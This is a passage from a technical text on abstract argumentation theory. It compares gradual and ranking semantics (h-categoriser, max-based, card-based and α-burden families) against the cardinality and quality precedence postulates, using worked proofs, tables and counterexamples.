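The drawback of counting attackers first is clearest in an extreme case. Suppose argument a has two attackers, each attacked by 100 unattacked arguments, and argument b has one unattacked attacker.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Bbs, step 1 | 3 | 2 |
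| Bbs, step 2 | 1.02 | 2 |
| Dbs, length 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dbs, length 3 | −200 | 0 |

Both rankings put b above a. At step 2 the burden of a is 1 + 2/101, barely more than the 1 of an unattacked argument, but step 1 has already decided the order. Any semantics that satisfies CP gives the same result, because CP depends only on the number of direct attackers, and a has two while b has one. A participant can therefore push an argument below a rival by making a hopeless objection, and no number of refutations will restore its rank.

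Amgoud and Ben-Naim defend counting attackers for decisions, where an objection usually keeps some force after a reply, as in their example of the red car and the blue car. In their work on weighted graphs, Amgoud and colleagues also call CP a viable choice for decisions that involve several criteria. In such decisions, an attack may represent an option's weakness on one criterion, and a reply often reduces that weakness without removing it.

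The car story, with the red car costing 1,000 euros more, supports counting attackers first only if the replies are few or weak. Suppose each reply to an objection against the blue car cuts that objection's remaining expected cost by 10%. After seven replies to each objection, their total expected cost is about 957 euros, less than the extra price of the red car, so the blue car becomes the better choice. After a hundred replies to each, the total is about five cents. A ranking that satisfies CP still places the red car higher in both cases.

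CP does have one practical advantage. When two arguments have different numbers of attackers, their order depends only on those numbers, so missing replies, late replies and mistakes about who answered whom don't change it. This stability might suit a first sorting of a long list of options, before anyone has examined the objections closely. But it doesn't help someone who already has the replies and finds them convincing, because CP ignores them whenever the numbers of attackers differ.

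### A single score that satisfies CP

Lexicographic comparison is not the only way to put number first. Amgoud and colleagues achieved it with one score per argument in the weighted card-based semantics, where "card" is short for cardinality. It applies to graphs in which each argument a has a basic strength w(a) between 0 and 1. An attacker is founded if its basic strength is greater than 0, and AttF(a) is the set of a's founded attackers. The final strength of a is

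Deg(a) = w(a) / (1 + |AttF(a)| + (sum of Deg(x) over all x in AttF(a)) / |AttF(a)|).

If a has no founded attackers, the last term is 0 and Deg(a) = w(a). Otherwise the denominator is 1 plus the number of founded attackers plus their average strength.

On the test graph with every basic strength at 1, the unattacked arguments h, g and e keep a strength of 1, and b, c and d each get 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3. The attackers of a have an average strength of 1/3, so a gets 1/(1 + 2 + 1/3) = 0.3 and again ranks below b.

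CP holds because the formula averages the attackers' strengths. Every founded attacker has a final strength above 0 and at most 1, so the average also lies in this range, however many attackers there are, and adds no more to the denominator than counting one extra attacker would. With basic strengths of 1, an argument with n attackers therefore scores at least 1/(n + 2) and less than 1/(n + 1). One attacker gives a score from 1/3 up to but not including 1/2, and two give a score from 1/4 up to but not including 1/3. These ranges never overlap, so the attackers' strength only affects where a score falls within the range set by their number. The h-categoriser uses a sum of strengths in place of the average and count, so it allows two weak attackers to match one strong one, which this formula does not.

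In the case with 100 replies to each objection, the two attackers of a each have a strength of 1/102. So a gets 1/(3 + 1/102), or about 0.332, while b gets 1/3, or about 0.333. Adding more replies brings a's score closer to 1/3, but it never reaches it.

Weights create another difficulty, because a negligible difference in an attacker's basic strength can roughly halve the strength of its target. An unattacked attacker with a basic strength of 0.01 still counts as one full attacker, and it cuts a target of basic strength 1 to 1/2.01, just under a half. If the attacker's basic strength were exactly 0, it would be left out of the count and the target would keep its full strength of 1.

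Amgoud and colleagues describe the card-based semantics as the first to satisfy CP. This holds only among the weighted semantics they compared, since Dbs and Bbs had satisfied the unweighted postulate four years earlier. Amgoud, Doder and Vesic (2021) give the journal treatment in *Evaluation of argument strength in attack graphs*. In *Bases for Weighted Gradual Semantics and Inverse Problems in Argumentation Theory*, Libman, Oren and Yun (2026) count the card-based semantics among the three weighted semantics that the literature concentrates on.

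### Cycles and the stopping point

In a graph with cycles, the card-based formula defines strengths in terms of each other, so Amgoud and colleagues start from the basic strengths and apply the formula repeatedly. They proved that the strengths converge on every graph and that the limits are the only values that satisfy the formula. Libman and colleagues place the semantics in a larger family whose iterations all converge to a unique fixed point.

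Dbs and Bbs treat a cycle like an endless chain. The two arguments about Nixon attack each other, so each has exactly one linear discussion of every length, and its counts are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on. Its burden numbers are 1, 2, 1.5, 1.67, 1.6 and so on. The two arguments tie, as do all the arguments in any graph that consists of a single cycle, whether its length is odd or even. An argument whose only attacker is itself gets the same numbers as each argument about Nixon.

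Amgoud and Ben-Naim acknowledge that this unrolling ignores any dependence between an argument and its attacker, or between two attackers. In the four-argument version of the proof, a single argument, h, attacks both c and d. Both rankings give argument a the same numbers in that graph as in the test graph, where c and d have separate attackers.

Most comparisons are decided early, even when the sequences continue. Bonzon and colleagues work through a graph of five arguments, u, v, w, y and z. In it, u attacks v and w, w attacks z, and there is a cycle in which v attacks z, z attacks y, and y attacks v.

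| Argument | Attackers | Dbs, length 2 | Dbs, length 3 | Bbs, step 1 | Bbs, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y | z | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| w | u | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z | v, w | 2 | −3 | 3 | 1.83 |
| v | u, y | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2.5 |

Both rankings give u ≻ y ≻ w ≻ z ≻ v without following the cycle any further. The h-categoriser puts z above w instead, because u weakens both of z's attackers, while u itself attacks w at full strength.

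Ties are harder to confirm because two arguments tie only if their sequences agree at every entry, and a program cannot check infinitely many entries. In a graph without cycles, the counts reach 0 and the burden numbers stop changing past the length of the longest path. For graphs with cycles, Amgoud and Ben-Naim "strongly conjecture" that Dbs has a threshold length, and that counts equal up to that length stay equal after it. They expect the threshold to depend on the length of the longest cycle that repeats no argument, and they say Bbs probably has a threshold too. In 2023 Bonzon and colleagues still reported the threshold for Dbs as a conjecture.

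The reason Amgoud and Ben-Naim give for the existence of a threshold is doubtful. They say that counts which never settle evolve cyclically, but if three arguments all attack each other, the counts for each are −1, 2, −4, 8 and so on without limit. Still, it is easy to prove that a threshold exists for both rankings. A finite graph has finitely many pairs of arguments, and any pair whose sequences differ must first differ at some finite place. The latest of these places is a threshold. However, a programmer needs a bound known in advance, which this proof does not give.

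Dbs never needs to compare discussions longer than the number of arguments in the graph. Let the graph have n arguments, and let M be the n × n matrix with a 1 wherever the column's argument attacks the row's argument and a 0 elsewhere. The row sums of Mᵏ give the number of linear discussions of length k + 1 for each argument. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Mⁿ is a weighted sum of lower powers of M, including M⁰. The number of discussions of length n + 1 is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers at lengths 1 to n, with the same weights for every argument. Multiplying repeatedly by M extends this to every greater length, so two arguments with equal counts up to length n have equal counts at all lengths.

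This proof does not carry over to Bbs, because its burden numbers involve reciprocals and do not follow a linear rule. Amgoud and Ben-Naim suggest stopping at a fixed step as an approximation. Any strict order found by then is final, but later steps may break the remaining ties.

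## Rankings that look at the strongest attacker first

The two rankings that Amgoud and Ben-Naim presented in 2013 satisfy cardinality precedence (CP). In later work on weighted graphs, Amgoud and colleagues defined a max-based semantics that satisfies quality precedence (QP). Under this semantics, only the strongest attacker lowers an argument's strength.

### Max-based semantics

In a graph without initial weights, the strength of an argument a is

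Deg(a) = 1 / (1 + the maximum of Deg(x) over all attackers x of a).

If a has no attackers, the maximum counts as 0 and a has a strength of 1. No strength exceeds 1, so none falls below 1/2. The h-categoriser uses the same formula with a sum in place of the maximum.

The proof that it satisfies QP takes two lines.

1. If b has an attacker c with Deg(c) > Deg(d) for every attacker d of a, then the maximum for b is greater than the maximum for a.
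2. Since 1/(1 + m) falls as m rises, Deg(a) > Deg(b).

The first line also covers an unattacked a, whose maximum is 0, because Deg(c) is at least 1/2.

In the seven-argument test graph, h, g and e are unattacked and get 1. Each of b, c and d has an unattacked attacker and gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Arguments c and d attack a, so a gets 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and ranks above b.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex had already used a maximum in 2005, in the paper that introduced gradual semantics. In their approach, one function combines the values of an argument's attackers, and a second, decreasing function turns the result into the argument's own value. If the first function is a sum and the second is 1/(1 + m), where m is the combined value, this gives the h-categoriser. The approach also covers an older labelling with the values +, ? and −, in which the first function takes the maximum and the second swaps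 + and − and leaves ? unchanged. Max-based semantics combines the maximum from the labelling with 1/(1 + m) from the h-categoriser.

### Fibonacci ratios and the grounded semantics

Amgoud and Beuselinck proved in *Equivalence of Semantics in Argumentation* (2021) that max-based strengths on unweighted graphs are always ratios of consecutive Fibonacci numbers, or the limit of these ratios. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ...) from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it. The ratios are 1/1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8, 8/13 and so on.

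If an argument's strongest attacker has strength p/q, the formula gives the argument strength 1/(1 + p/q) = q/(p + q). When p and q are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, so are q and p + q. Each attack therefore moves one place along the list of ratios, starting from 1/1 for an unattacked argument. The ratios alternate above and below their limit of about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. In a chain of six arguments where each attacks the next, the order from best to worst is first, third, fifth, sixth, fourth, second.

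An argument's ratio depends on the round in which the grounded semantics settles its status, where a round is one application of the characteristic function F. The table lists the groups from highest to lowest for a graph that takes three rounds.

| Status under the grounded semantics | Max-based strength |
|---|---|
| In, since round 1 | 1 |
| In, since round 2 | 2/3 |
| In, since round 3 | 5/8 |
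| Undecided | 0.618… |
| Out, with its earliest accepted attacker from round 3 | 8/13 |
| Out, with its earliest accepted attacker from round 2 | 3/5 |
| Out, with its earliest accepted attacker from round 1 | 1/2 |

Amgoud and Beuselinck say that one semantics refines another if it keeps all of the other's strict comparisons and may break some of its ties. Max-based semantics refines the grounded semantics. For example, in the chain where x attacks y and y attacks z, the grounded semantics ranks x and z equally, but max-based semantics ranks x higher. Beuselinck also characterised other semantics through number series in the 2023 thesis.

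Amgoud and Beuselinck proved that the h-categoriser and the card-based semantics do not refine the grounded semantics, because each ranks some pairs of arguments in the opposite order. On the test graph, the grounded semantics accepts a and rejects b, but the card-based semantics scores a at 0.3 and b at 1/3. The h-categoriser scores both at 1/2 on that graph, but a third attacker as weak as c and d would lower a's score to 1/(1 + 3/2) = 0.4, below b's.

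Max-based semantics ties all undecided arguments. Suppose the two arguments about Nixon, which attack each other, both attack a third argument, and the third attacks a fourth. Dung's preferred semantics has two extensions, one for each choice between the Nixon arguments. Either choice defeats the third argument, so the fourth belongs to both extensions. Max-based semantics gives all four arguments the value 0.618. It never reverses a strict comparison made by the preferred or stable semantics, but it can tie arguments that they rank differently.

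The choice of decreasing function affects the ranking only when arguments have initial weights. The Euler-max-based semantics replaces 1/(1 + m) with e⁻ᵐ, where m is the strength of the strongest attacker. Its values along a chain are 1, 0.37, 0.69, 0.50, 0.61 and so on, and Amgoud and Beuselinck proved that it gives the same ranking as max-based semantics on every unweighted graph. In weighted graphs, both semantics multiply the result by the argument's initial weight, and their rankings can differ. In one example, b attacks c and c attacks a, with weights of 0.6252 for a, 0.3939 for b and 0.8107 for c. Max-based semantics ranks a just above b, at 0.3953 against 0.3939, while the Euler version ranks a below b, at 0.362.

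### The comparisons that QP forces

The two formulas agree on unweighted graphs because QP alone determines every strict comparison they make there.

1. Unattacked arguments rank above all others, because QP implies void precedence (VP).
2. Arguments with an unattacked attacker rank below all others. Any other argument has only attackers that rank below the unattacked ones, so QP puts it higher.
3. Of the arguments not yet placed, those whose attackers all belong to the bottom group rank above the rest. Each of the rest has at least one attacker from outside the bottom group, and this attacker outranks everything in that group.
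4. Of the arguments still not placed, those with an attacker from the group in step 3 rank below the rest, whose attackers all rank lower than that group.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 places the groups in the table above one after another, from the top and the bottom towards the middle, until only the undecided arguments remain. Every semantics that satisfies QP therefore refines max-based semantics on unweighted graphs, and so refines the grounded semantics too. Semantics that satisfy QP can differ only in how they order arguments that max-based semantics ties.

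This limits how far a designer who adopts QP can move away from Dung. Amgoud and Ben-Naim wanted attacks to weaken their targets instead of killing them, and under max-based semantics every argument does keep a strength of at least 1/2. But under QP, no argument that the grounded semantics rejects can rank as high as one it accepts. If b has one unanswered objection and a has fifty objections, each with one unanswered reply, a must rank higher than b, just as it would if attacks killed their targets.

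### Does the grounded semantics satisfy QP?

In 2016, Bonzon and colleagues reported that the grounded semantics, treated as a two-level ranking, satisfies QP but not VP. It violates both on the chain of x, y and z.

The claim still fails if QP is applied only to arguments that have attackers. For a counterexample, let c attack b, and let d attack both itself and a.

| Argument | Attackers | Grounded status | Two levels | Three levels |
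|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | none | in | top | top |
| d | d | undecided | bottom | middle |
| a | d | undecided | bottom | middle |
| b | c | out | bottom | bottom |

With two levels, c outranks d. Since c attacks b and only d attacks a, QP requires a to rank strictly above b. The two-level ranking ties them because it treats an undefeated argument the same as one that an accepted argument defeats.

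With three levels, a ranks above b, as QP requires. The same holds for any two attacked arguments a and b where some attacker c of b outranks every attacker of a. Because c outranks another argument, it must be either in or undecided. If c is in, then b is out, and a is not out because none of its attackers is in. If c is undecided, then all attackers of a are out, so a is in, while b is not.

In 2023, Bonzon and colleagues reversed their claim and listed the grounded semantics as violating QP. Their counterexample has five arguments but relies on the same contrast between an accepted attacker and an undecided one. They add that the grounded semantics satisfies a weak version of QP, which has the same condition but requires only that argument a rank at least as high as b. This is correct when the ranking has two levels. If a has attackers, the condition implies that c is in, which puts b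 on the lower level. If a has no attackers, it is on the upper level.

The 2023 table also includes the three-level version under another name. In 2011, da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata proposed fuzzy labelling to model how an agent changes its mind when its sources are only partly trustworthy. When the agent trusts every source fully, each argument starts at 1. Each step then replaces its value with the average of that value and 1 minus the value of its strongest attacker. Amgoud and Beuselinck, who call this method trust-based semantics, proved that the values converge to 1 for arguments that are in, 1/2 for undecided arguments and 0 for arguments that are out. The table thus includes what is in effect the grounded semantics twice, in a two-level version that fails QP and a three-level version that satisfies it.

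Strictly, the second entry is also wrong. Bonzon and colleagues list fuzzy labelling as satisfying QP but not VP, but their proof compares the strongest attacker of each argument and does not cover the case where one argument has no attackers. In the chain, fuzzy labelling gives y a value of 0, so y does not weaken z, and z ties with the unattacked x. Max-based semantics avoids this because its strengths never reach 0.

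### A thousand attackers count as one

Under max-based semantics, an argument with one unattacked attacker has a strength of 1/2, and so does an argument with a thousand. A new attacker has no effect unless it is stronger than all the existing ones. The same rule applies to attacks on an attacker, so an attacker with a hundred unattacked attackers of its own has a strength of 1/2, as it would with one.

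This restores the assumption that Amgoud and Ben-Naim called existence, under which one successful attack has the same effect as any number of them. In their car sale example, the buyer's first unanswered objection would lower the seller's argument from 1 to 1/2, and the other two would not lower it further.

Ignoring the number of attackers makes sense when one sound objection settles the matter. For example, a mathematical proof with three fatal gaps is no more wrong than a proof with one. But in such cases an attack defeats its target outright, so the grounded semantics already gives the answer and there is little need for a graded ranking.

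### Strongest first, with number as the tie-breaker

At least on graphs without cycles, a ranking can satisfy QP without ignoring the number of attackers in this way. QP applies only when one argument's strongest attacker outranks the other's, so a designer can still use the number of attackers when the strongest attackers tie.

Max-based semantics violates QP if its ties are broken by counting attackers. Suppose b has one attacker, c, which has one unattacked attacker. Suppose a has two attackers, each with two unattacked attackers. Max-based semantics gives c and both attackers of a the value 1/2, and it gives a and b the value 2/3. The tie-break then ranks c above the attackers of a, and b above a, because c and b have fewer attackers. But QP requires a to rank above b, because c outranks every attacker of a.

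The tie-breaking must therefore also apply when attackers are compared. One rule does this by listing each argument's attackers from highest-ranked to lowest and comparing two lists place by place.

- At the first place where the attackers do not tie, the argument with the lower-ranked attacker ranks higher.
- If one list ends before any such place, the argument with the shorter list ranks higher.
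- If both lists end together without a difference, the arguments tie.

Leximin, a rule in welfare economics, has the same form. It compares two societies by their worst-off members, then by their second worst-off, and so on.

When there are no cycles of attacks, the rule can build its ranking in stages, even though it uses the ranking it defines. The depth of an argument is the length of the longest path of attacks that leads to it. Unattacked arguments have depth 0, and they tie because their lists are empty. Every attacker has a smaller depth than its target, so the rule can rank all arguments up to depth 1, then up to depth 2, and so on, each time comparing lists of arguments it has already ranked. The resulting ranking is total and transitive.

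The rule satisfies QP. If some attacker of b outranks every attacker of a, then either the lists differ at the first place, where a has the weaker attacker, or a's list is empty and therefore shorter. Adding an attacker always lowers an argument's rank, because its list becomes longer and the attacker at each existing place is at least as strong as before.

| Attackers of a | Attackers of b | Max-based | Strongest first |
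|---|---|---|---|
| one unattacked | a thousand unattacked | tie | a higher |
| two, each with one unattacked attacker | one unattacked | a higher | a higher |
| one unattacked, and three with one unattacked attacker each | two unattacked | tie | a higher |
| two, each with two unattacked attackers | one, with one unattacked attacker | tie | a higher |

The third row shows that the number of attackers plays a minor role. Argument a has four attackers and b has two, but the lists differ in second place, which settles the comparison before either list ends. A designer who wants number to matter more could compare the strongest attackers first and then the number of attackers. If the same rule is used throughout to compare attackers, this also satisfies QP, and it ranks b higher in the third row.

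Of the thirteen semantics in the 2023 table by Bonzon and colleagues, only fuzzy labelling has a positive entry for QP, and it ignores additional attackers of equal strength. QP does not require this on graphs without cycles, because the strongest-first rule satisfies QP there and still takes those attackers into account.

When a graph has cycles, QP sometimes does prevent a ranking from taking the number of attackers into account. Consider a graph with two separate parts, a pair and a trio. The pair is the two arguments about Nixon, which attack each other, and the trio is three arguments that all attack one another. By abstraction, a total ranking must tie the arguments within each part. If the pair ranked above the trio, each member of the pair would have an attacker that outranks all attackers of the trio, so QP would put the trio above the pair, which is a contradiction. Ranking the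 trio above the pair leads to a contradiction in the same way. Any total ranking that satisfies abstraction and QP must therefore tie all five arguments, although each member of the trio has two attackers and each member of the pair has only one.

Even without cycles, making the ranking finer has a drawback. Suppose b has one attacker, which has two unanswered replies, and a has a thousand attackers, each with three unanswered replies. Max-based semantics ties a and b at 2/3 because it does not distinguish two replies from three. The strongest-first rule does, so it ranks b's attacker above a's attackers and therefore ranks a above b. A thousand objections then do less harm than one objection that is barely stronger than each of them. Any semantics that satisfies QP must also rank a above b if it ranks an argument with three unanswered replies below an argument with two.

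## Rankings that trade number against strength

The h-categoriser gives neither the number of attackers nor their strength absolute precedence. It adds up the strengths of an argument's attackers, so every attacker does some harm and enough weak attackers do as much harm as a strong one. The score of an argument a is

Cat(a) = 1 / (1 + the sum of Cat(x) over all attackers x of a).

An unattacked argument has an empty sum, so it scores 1. Since 1/(1 + m) falls as the sum m rises, a ranks above b exactly when a's attackers have a smaller total strength than b's.

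### From trees to graphs with cycles

In *A logic-based theory of deductive arguments*, Besnard and Hunter (2001) worked with arguments from classical logic. Each argument is a minimal consistent set of formulas together with a formula that the set proves. They arranged these arguments in trees, with the disputed argument at the root and each argument's counterarguments as its children. A tree has no cycles, so one can compute the scores from the leaves to the root.

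Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex applied the same function to arbitrary graphs in 2005, but Amgoud and colleagues point out that they did not prove it well defined on graphs with cycles. On those graphs, the scores must solve a system of equations, one for each argument, which might have no solution or several. Pu and colleagues proved in 2014 that the h-categoriser's equations always have exactly one solution.

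Social abstract argumentation, a similar method that Leite and Martins proposed in 2011, lacks this guarantee. In it, people vote on arguments. If all arguments have the same votes, one version gives each argument a score of 1/(1 + ε) times the product of (1 − s) over all its attackers, where s is the attacker's score and ε is a small positive constant. *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (2017) proves that the solution is unique for up to three arguments but may not be for more.

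Four arguments are enough for a counterexample. Let p and q each attack r and s, and let r and s each attack p and q. With ε = 0.1, the equations have three solutions:

- all four arguments score 0.366,
- p and q score 0.889, and r and s score 0.011,
- p and q score 0.011, and r and s score 0.889.

These solutions give three different rankings. The h-categoriser's only solution for this graph gives all four arguments 1/2. If p and q score x, and r and s score y, then x(1 + 2y) = 1 and y(1 + 2x) = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y, so 2x² + x = 1 and x = 1/2.

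### Why the h-categoriser satisfies neither postulate

Below, a "reply" is an unattacked argument that attacks exactly one of the attackers. Suppose b's only attacker is unattacked, so b's score is 1/2. The table compares b with three versions of a.

| Attackers of a | Their total strength | Score of a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| two, with one reply each | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0.5 | tie |
| three, with one reply each | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 0.4 | b higher, against QP |
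| two, with two replies each | 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 | 0.6 | a higher, against CP |

The first row is the seven-argument test graph, where the tie violates both cardinality precedence (CP) and quality precedence (QP). Doder and colleagues mention two principles by Viana and Alcântara (2021) that do something similar to breaking this tie, for example by letting the strength of the attackers decide when their sums are equal. That would put a on top in the first row, but it would not rescue either postulate, because the other two rows would stay the same and they violate QP and CP without any tie.

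The h-categoriser follows both number and strength when the two agree. If b's attackers are at least as numerous and as strong as a's, and either more numerous or stronger, then b has the larger sum and ranks lower. Vesic (2021) checks the weighted version against fifteen principles in *Reasoning, arguing, ranking and aggregating* and finds that it satisfies all except CP and QP.

### Compensation at a given degree

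Amgoud and colleagues defined a precise form of compensation in 2016. A semantics compensates at degree (n, i) if, in every graph, an argument with n attackers, each of which has i replies, ranks equal to an argument whose only attacker is unattacked. The number i measures how weak the attackers are, and n is how many of them it takes to match one strong attacker.

Under the h-categoriser, an attacker with i replies scores 1/(1 + i), so n such attackers have a total strength of n/(1 + i). This equals 1, the strength of one unattacked attacker, exactly when n = i + 1. For example, two attackers with one reply each match one unattacked attacker, as do eleven with ten replies each.

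Vesic asks why two attackers with one reply each should do as much harm as one unattacked attacker. This follows from the function 1/(1 + m), where m is the total strength of an argument's attackers, because it gives an attacker with one reply a strength of 1/2. With e⁻ᵐ instead, that attacker's strength would be about 0.37, so two of them would do less harm than one unattacked attacker and three would do more. Both functions fall smoothly from 1 towards 0, and the idea of adding up attackers gives no reason to prefer either.

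Compensation is also harder to satisfy when its degree is specified. On weighted graphs, the fuzzy labelling of da Costa Pereira and colleagues compensates in the looser sense of violating both CP and QP, but Doder and colleagues prove that it does not compensate at any degree (n, i). When every source is fully trusted, the labelling ranks arguments as the three-level grounded semantics does, so an argument whose attackers are all attacked never ties with one that has an unattacked attacker.

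### The α-burden semantics

To let a designer choose the degree, Amgoud and colleagues introduced a family of semantics with a parameter α, which can be any positive number. Each argument a gets a burden number

s(a) = 1 + (the sum of 1/s(x)^α over all attackers x of a)^(1/α).

An unattacked argument has a burden of 1, and arguments with smaller burdens rank higher. If one treats 1/s(x) as the strength of attacker x, the formula raises each strength to the power α, adds the results and takes the α-th root. This is a p-norm when α is 1 or more. Raising strengths of 1 or less to a high power shrinks the small ones most, so strong attackers count for more as α grows.

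The condition for compensation at degree (n, i) takes four steps.

1. A reply has no attackers, so its burden is 1.
2. An attacker with i replies has a burden of 1 + i^(1/α).
3. If a has n such attackers, the sum in its formula is n/(1 + i^(1/α))^α. Taking the α-th root gives a a burden of 1 + n^(1/α)/(1 + i^(1/α)).
4. If b has one unattacked attacker, its burden is 1 + 1 = 2. So a and b tie exactly when n^(1/α) = 1 + i^(1/α).

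With one reply per attacker, the condition becomes n^(1/α) = 2, or n = 2^α. Amgoud and colleagues use three such attackers as their main example, which gives α = log₂ 3, or about 1.585. Below this value, a, with three weakened attackers, ranks lower than b, with one unattacked attacker. Above it, the order is reversed. The table shows a's burden for different numbers of attackers with one reply each; b's burden is always 2.

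| α | Two attackers | Three attackers | Ten attackers | Number that would match one unattacked attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 51 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.585 | 1.77 | 2 | 3.14 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.87 | 2.58 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 1.62 | 1.79 | 32 |

When 2^α is not a whole number, no number of such attackers does exactly as much harm as one unattacked attacker. At α = 0.5, for instance, two already do more.

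Amgoud and colleagues proved that a unique α exists for every degree with n > i. With t = 1/α, the condition becomes nᵗ − iᵗ = 1. The left side is 0 at t = 0, and if n > i it rises without limit as t grows, so it equals 1 at exactly one value of t. At t = 1 it is n − i, which is at least 1, so the solution has t ≤ 1 and α ≥ 1. If n ≤ i, the left side is never positive and no α works. For example, two attackers with three replies each always do less harm than one unattacked attacker. Doder and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2023 and called the restriction ad hoc.

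### Burden numbers at α = 1

When α = 1, the burden formula reduces to s(a) = 1 + the sum of 1/s(x). This is the h-categoriser's equation with each score replaced by its reciprocal, so s(a) = 1/Cat(a). The burden-based semantics (Bbs) of 2013 applies the same equation at each step. Amgoud and colleagues settled an open question by proving that Bbs's burden numbers converge on every graph and that their limits are these reciprocals.

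Bbs can reverse the h-categoriser's order because it compares the sequences of burden numbers from the first step instead of comparing their limits. Suppose a has two attackers, each with two unattacked attackers, and b has one unattacked attacker. The burden numbers of a are 1, 3 and then 1.67 at every later step, while those of b are 1 and then 2 at every later step. Bbs ranks b higher because 2 is less than 3 at step 1, while the h-categoriser ranks a higher because its limit of 1.67 is less than 2.

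The convergence proof covers every α and uses the same technique as the proof by Pu and colleagues. Raising the burdens of attackers lowers the burdens of their targets. If every burden starts at 1, the lowest possible value, the next round gives values that are too high or exact, the one after gives values that are too low or exact, and so on. The burdens rise over the even rounds and fall over the odd rounds, and any solution must lie between the two sequences. For the two arguments about Nixon, the burdens at α = 1 approach 1.618 from both sides.

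The gap always closes because each burden includes a constant 1. Multiplying all attackers' burdens by a factor π below 1 makes the rest of the target's burden grow by a factor of exactly 1/π, but the constant does not grow. The total therefore grows by a factor of less than 1/π, which brings the ratio between the low and high values closer to 1 with each pair of rounds. The social method has no such constant. On the four-argument graph above, if every score starts at 0.909, the scores in successive rounds are 0.008, 0.895, 0.010 and 0.891, and they continue to alternate between values near 0.889 and 0.011.

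### Every α violates both postulates

A single graph shows that no α satisfies either CP or QP. It consists of a chain in which x attacks y and y attacks z, plus an argument a with two attackers, each attacked by two arguments.

| Argument | Attackers | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| y | one, unattacked | 2 |
| a | two, with two replies each | 1 + 2^(1/α)/(1 + 2^(1/α)) |
| z | one, with one reply | 1.5 |

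Since 2^(1/α) is greater than 1, the fraction in a's burden lies strictly between 1/2 and 1, so a's burden is between 1.5 and 2. The ranking is therefore z ≻ a ≻ y for every α.

- CP requires y ≻ a, because y has one attacker and a has two.
- QP requires a ≻ z. The attacker of z is y, with a burden of 2, and each attacker of a has a burden of 1 + 2^(1/α), which is greater than 2. So y outranks both attackers of a.

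As α tends to infinity, the strongest attacker dominates the sum and the formula approaches 1 + the largest 1/s(x). The limiting burdens are the reciprocals of the max-based strengths. In the limit, a's burden falls to 1.5 and a ties with z. This tie does not violate QP, because y then also ties with the attackers of a. So the limit satisfies QP, although the ranking at every finite α violates it.

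Amgoud and colleagues describe a small α as giving more influence to the number of attacks, but it also gives more influence to the number of replies, so a very small α does not bring the ranking close to CP here. As α approaches 0, a's burden approaches 2 from below, so a never ranks below y. With three replies per attacker instead of two, the result is even further from CP. At α = 0.1, each of the two attackers then has a burden of about 59,000, and a's burden is only about 1.02.

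*Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* criticises the h-categoriser for not capturing acceptance under Dung's semantics well. A large α brings the family closer to Dung's semantics, but the same criticism applies at every finite α. If each attacker has one reply, more than 2^α attackers are enough to rank an argument that the grounded semantics accepts below one that it rejects.

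### A family that reaches both extremes

Doder and colleagues changed the formula so that a small α would favour number, and extended it to weighted graphs. If an argument a has basic weight w(a), its strength is

Deg(a) = w(a) / (1 + (the sum of Deg(x)^α over all attackers x of a)^k),

where k is the smaller of 1 and 1/α. When α is at least 1 and all weights are 1, the strengths are exactly the reciprocals of the 2016 burdens. When α is below 1, k is 1 and the formula no longer takes a root.

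The change fills the gap in the degrees of compensation. For α below 1, an attacker with i replies has strength 1/(1 + i), so n of them match one unattacked attacker when n = (1 + i)^α. Two attackers with three replies each now compensate for one unattacked attacker at α = 0.5, because (1 + 3)^0.5 = 2. Doder and colleagues prove that every degree (n, i) with n > 1 has a unique α. They exclude n = 1 because one weakened attacker should never match one at full strength.

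As α approaches 0, the contribution of each attacker with positive strength approaches 1, so the strength of a approaches w(a) divided by 1 plus the number of such attackers. This limit satisfies CP, but it does not depend on how strong those attackers are, so it ties y and z in the chain. As α grows, the limit is the weighted max-based semantics, which satisfies QP and does not depend on the number of attackers. Every α in between violates both postulates, but a small α can make the violation of CP hard to find. At α = 0.1, two attackers with 1,023 replies each weaken their target as much as one unattacked attacker would. With one more reply to each, their target ranks above the target of the single attacker.

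The new family can also trade the number of attackers against their strength when the arguments attacking them are themselves attacked, a case the degrees (n, i) do not cover. Doder and colleagues give a graph of this kind in which a has three attackers. At α = 2, each attacker has strength 0.518 and a scores 0.527, just above the 0.5 of an argument with one unattacked attacker. At α = 0.5, each attacker has strength 0.389 and a scores 0.348.

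For such cases they compare m attackers of strength c with a smaller number n of attackers of greater strength d. Two arguments of equal weight with these attackers tie when m × c^α = n × d^α. Solving for α gives

α = log(m/n) / log(d/c),

which is always positive and unique. So α has a direct interpretation: one attacker does as much harm as 2^α attackers of half its strength. The h-categoriser has α = 1, so it balances the groups when m × c = n × d.

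If the attackers within a group have different strengths, the two groups do equal harm when their sums of powers are equal. Suppose that one group has more attackers and the other contains the strongest attacker. When α is close to 0, each attacker contributes almost 1, so the larger group does more harm. When α is large, the strongest attacker outweighs the larger group. The sums change continuously, so they must be equal at some α in between. Doder and colleagues prove that such an α exists for any two groups of this kind, but they do not claim that it is unique when strengths differ within a group.

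### What could justify a value of α

The parameter α sets how much the number of attackers counts against their strength. The graph does not determine its value, and Vesic leaves the choice of degree to the user. A designer who avoids CP and QP therefore still has to choose a trade-off, from infinitely many options.

Doder and colleagues prove that any two different values of α in their family produce different rankings on at least one graph. Setting α to 1.5 rather than 1.51 therefore changes the ranking on some graph, and a designer would find it difficult to defend the difference.

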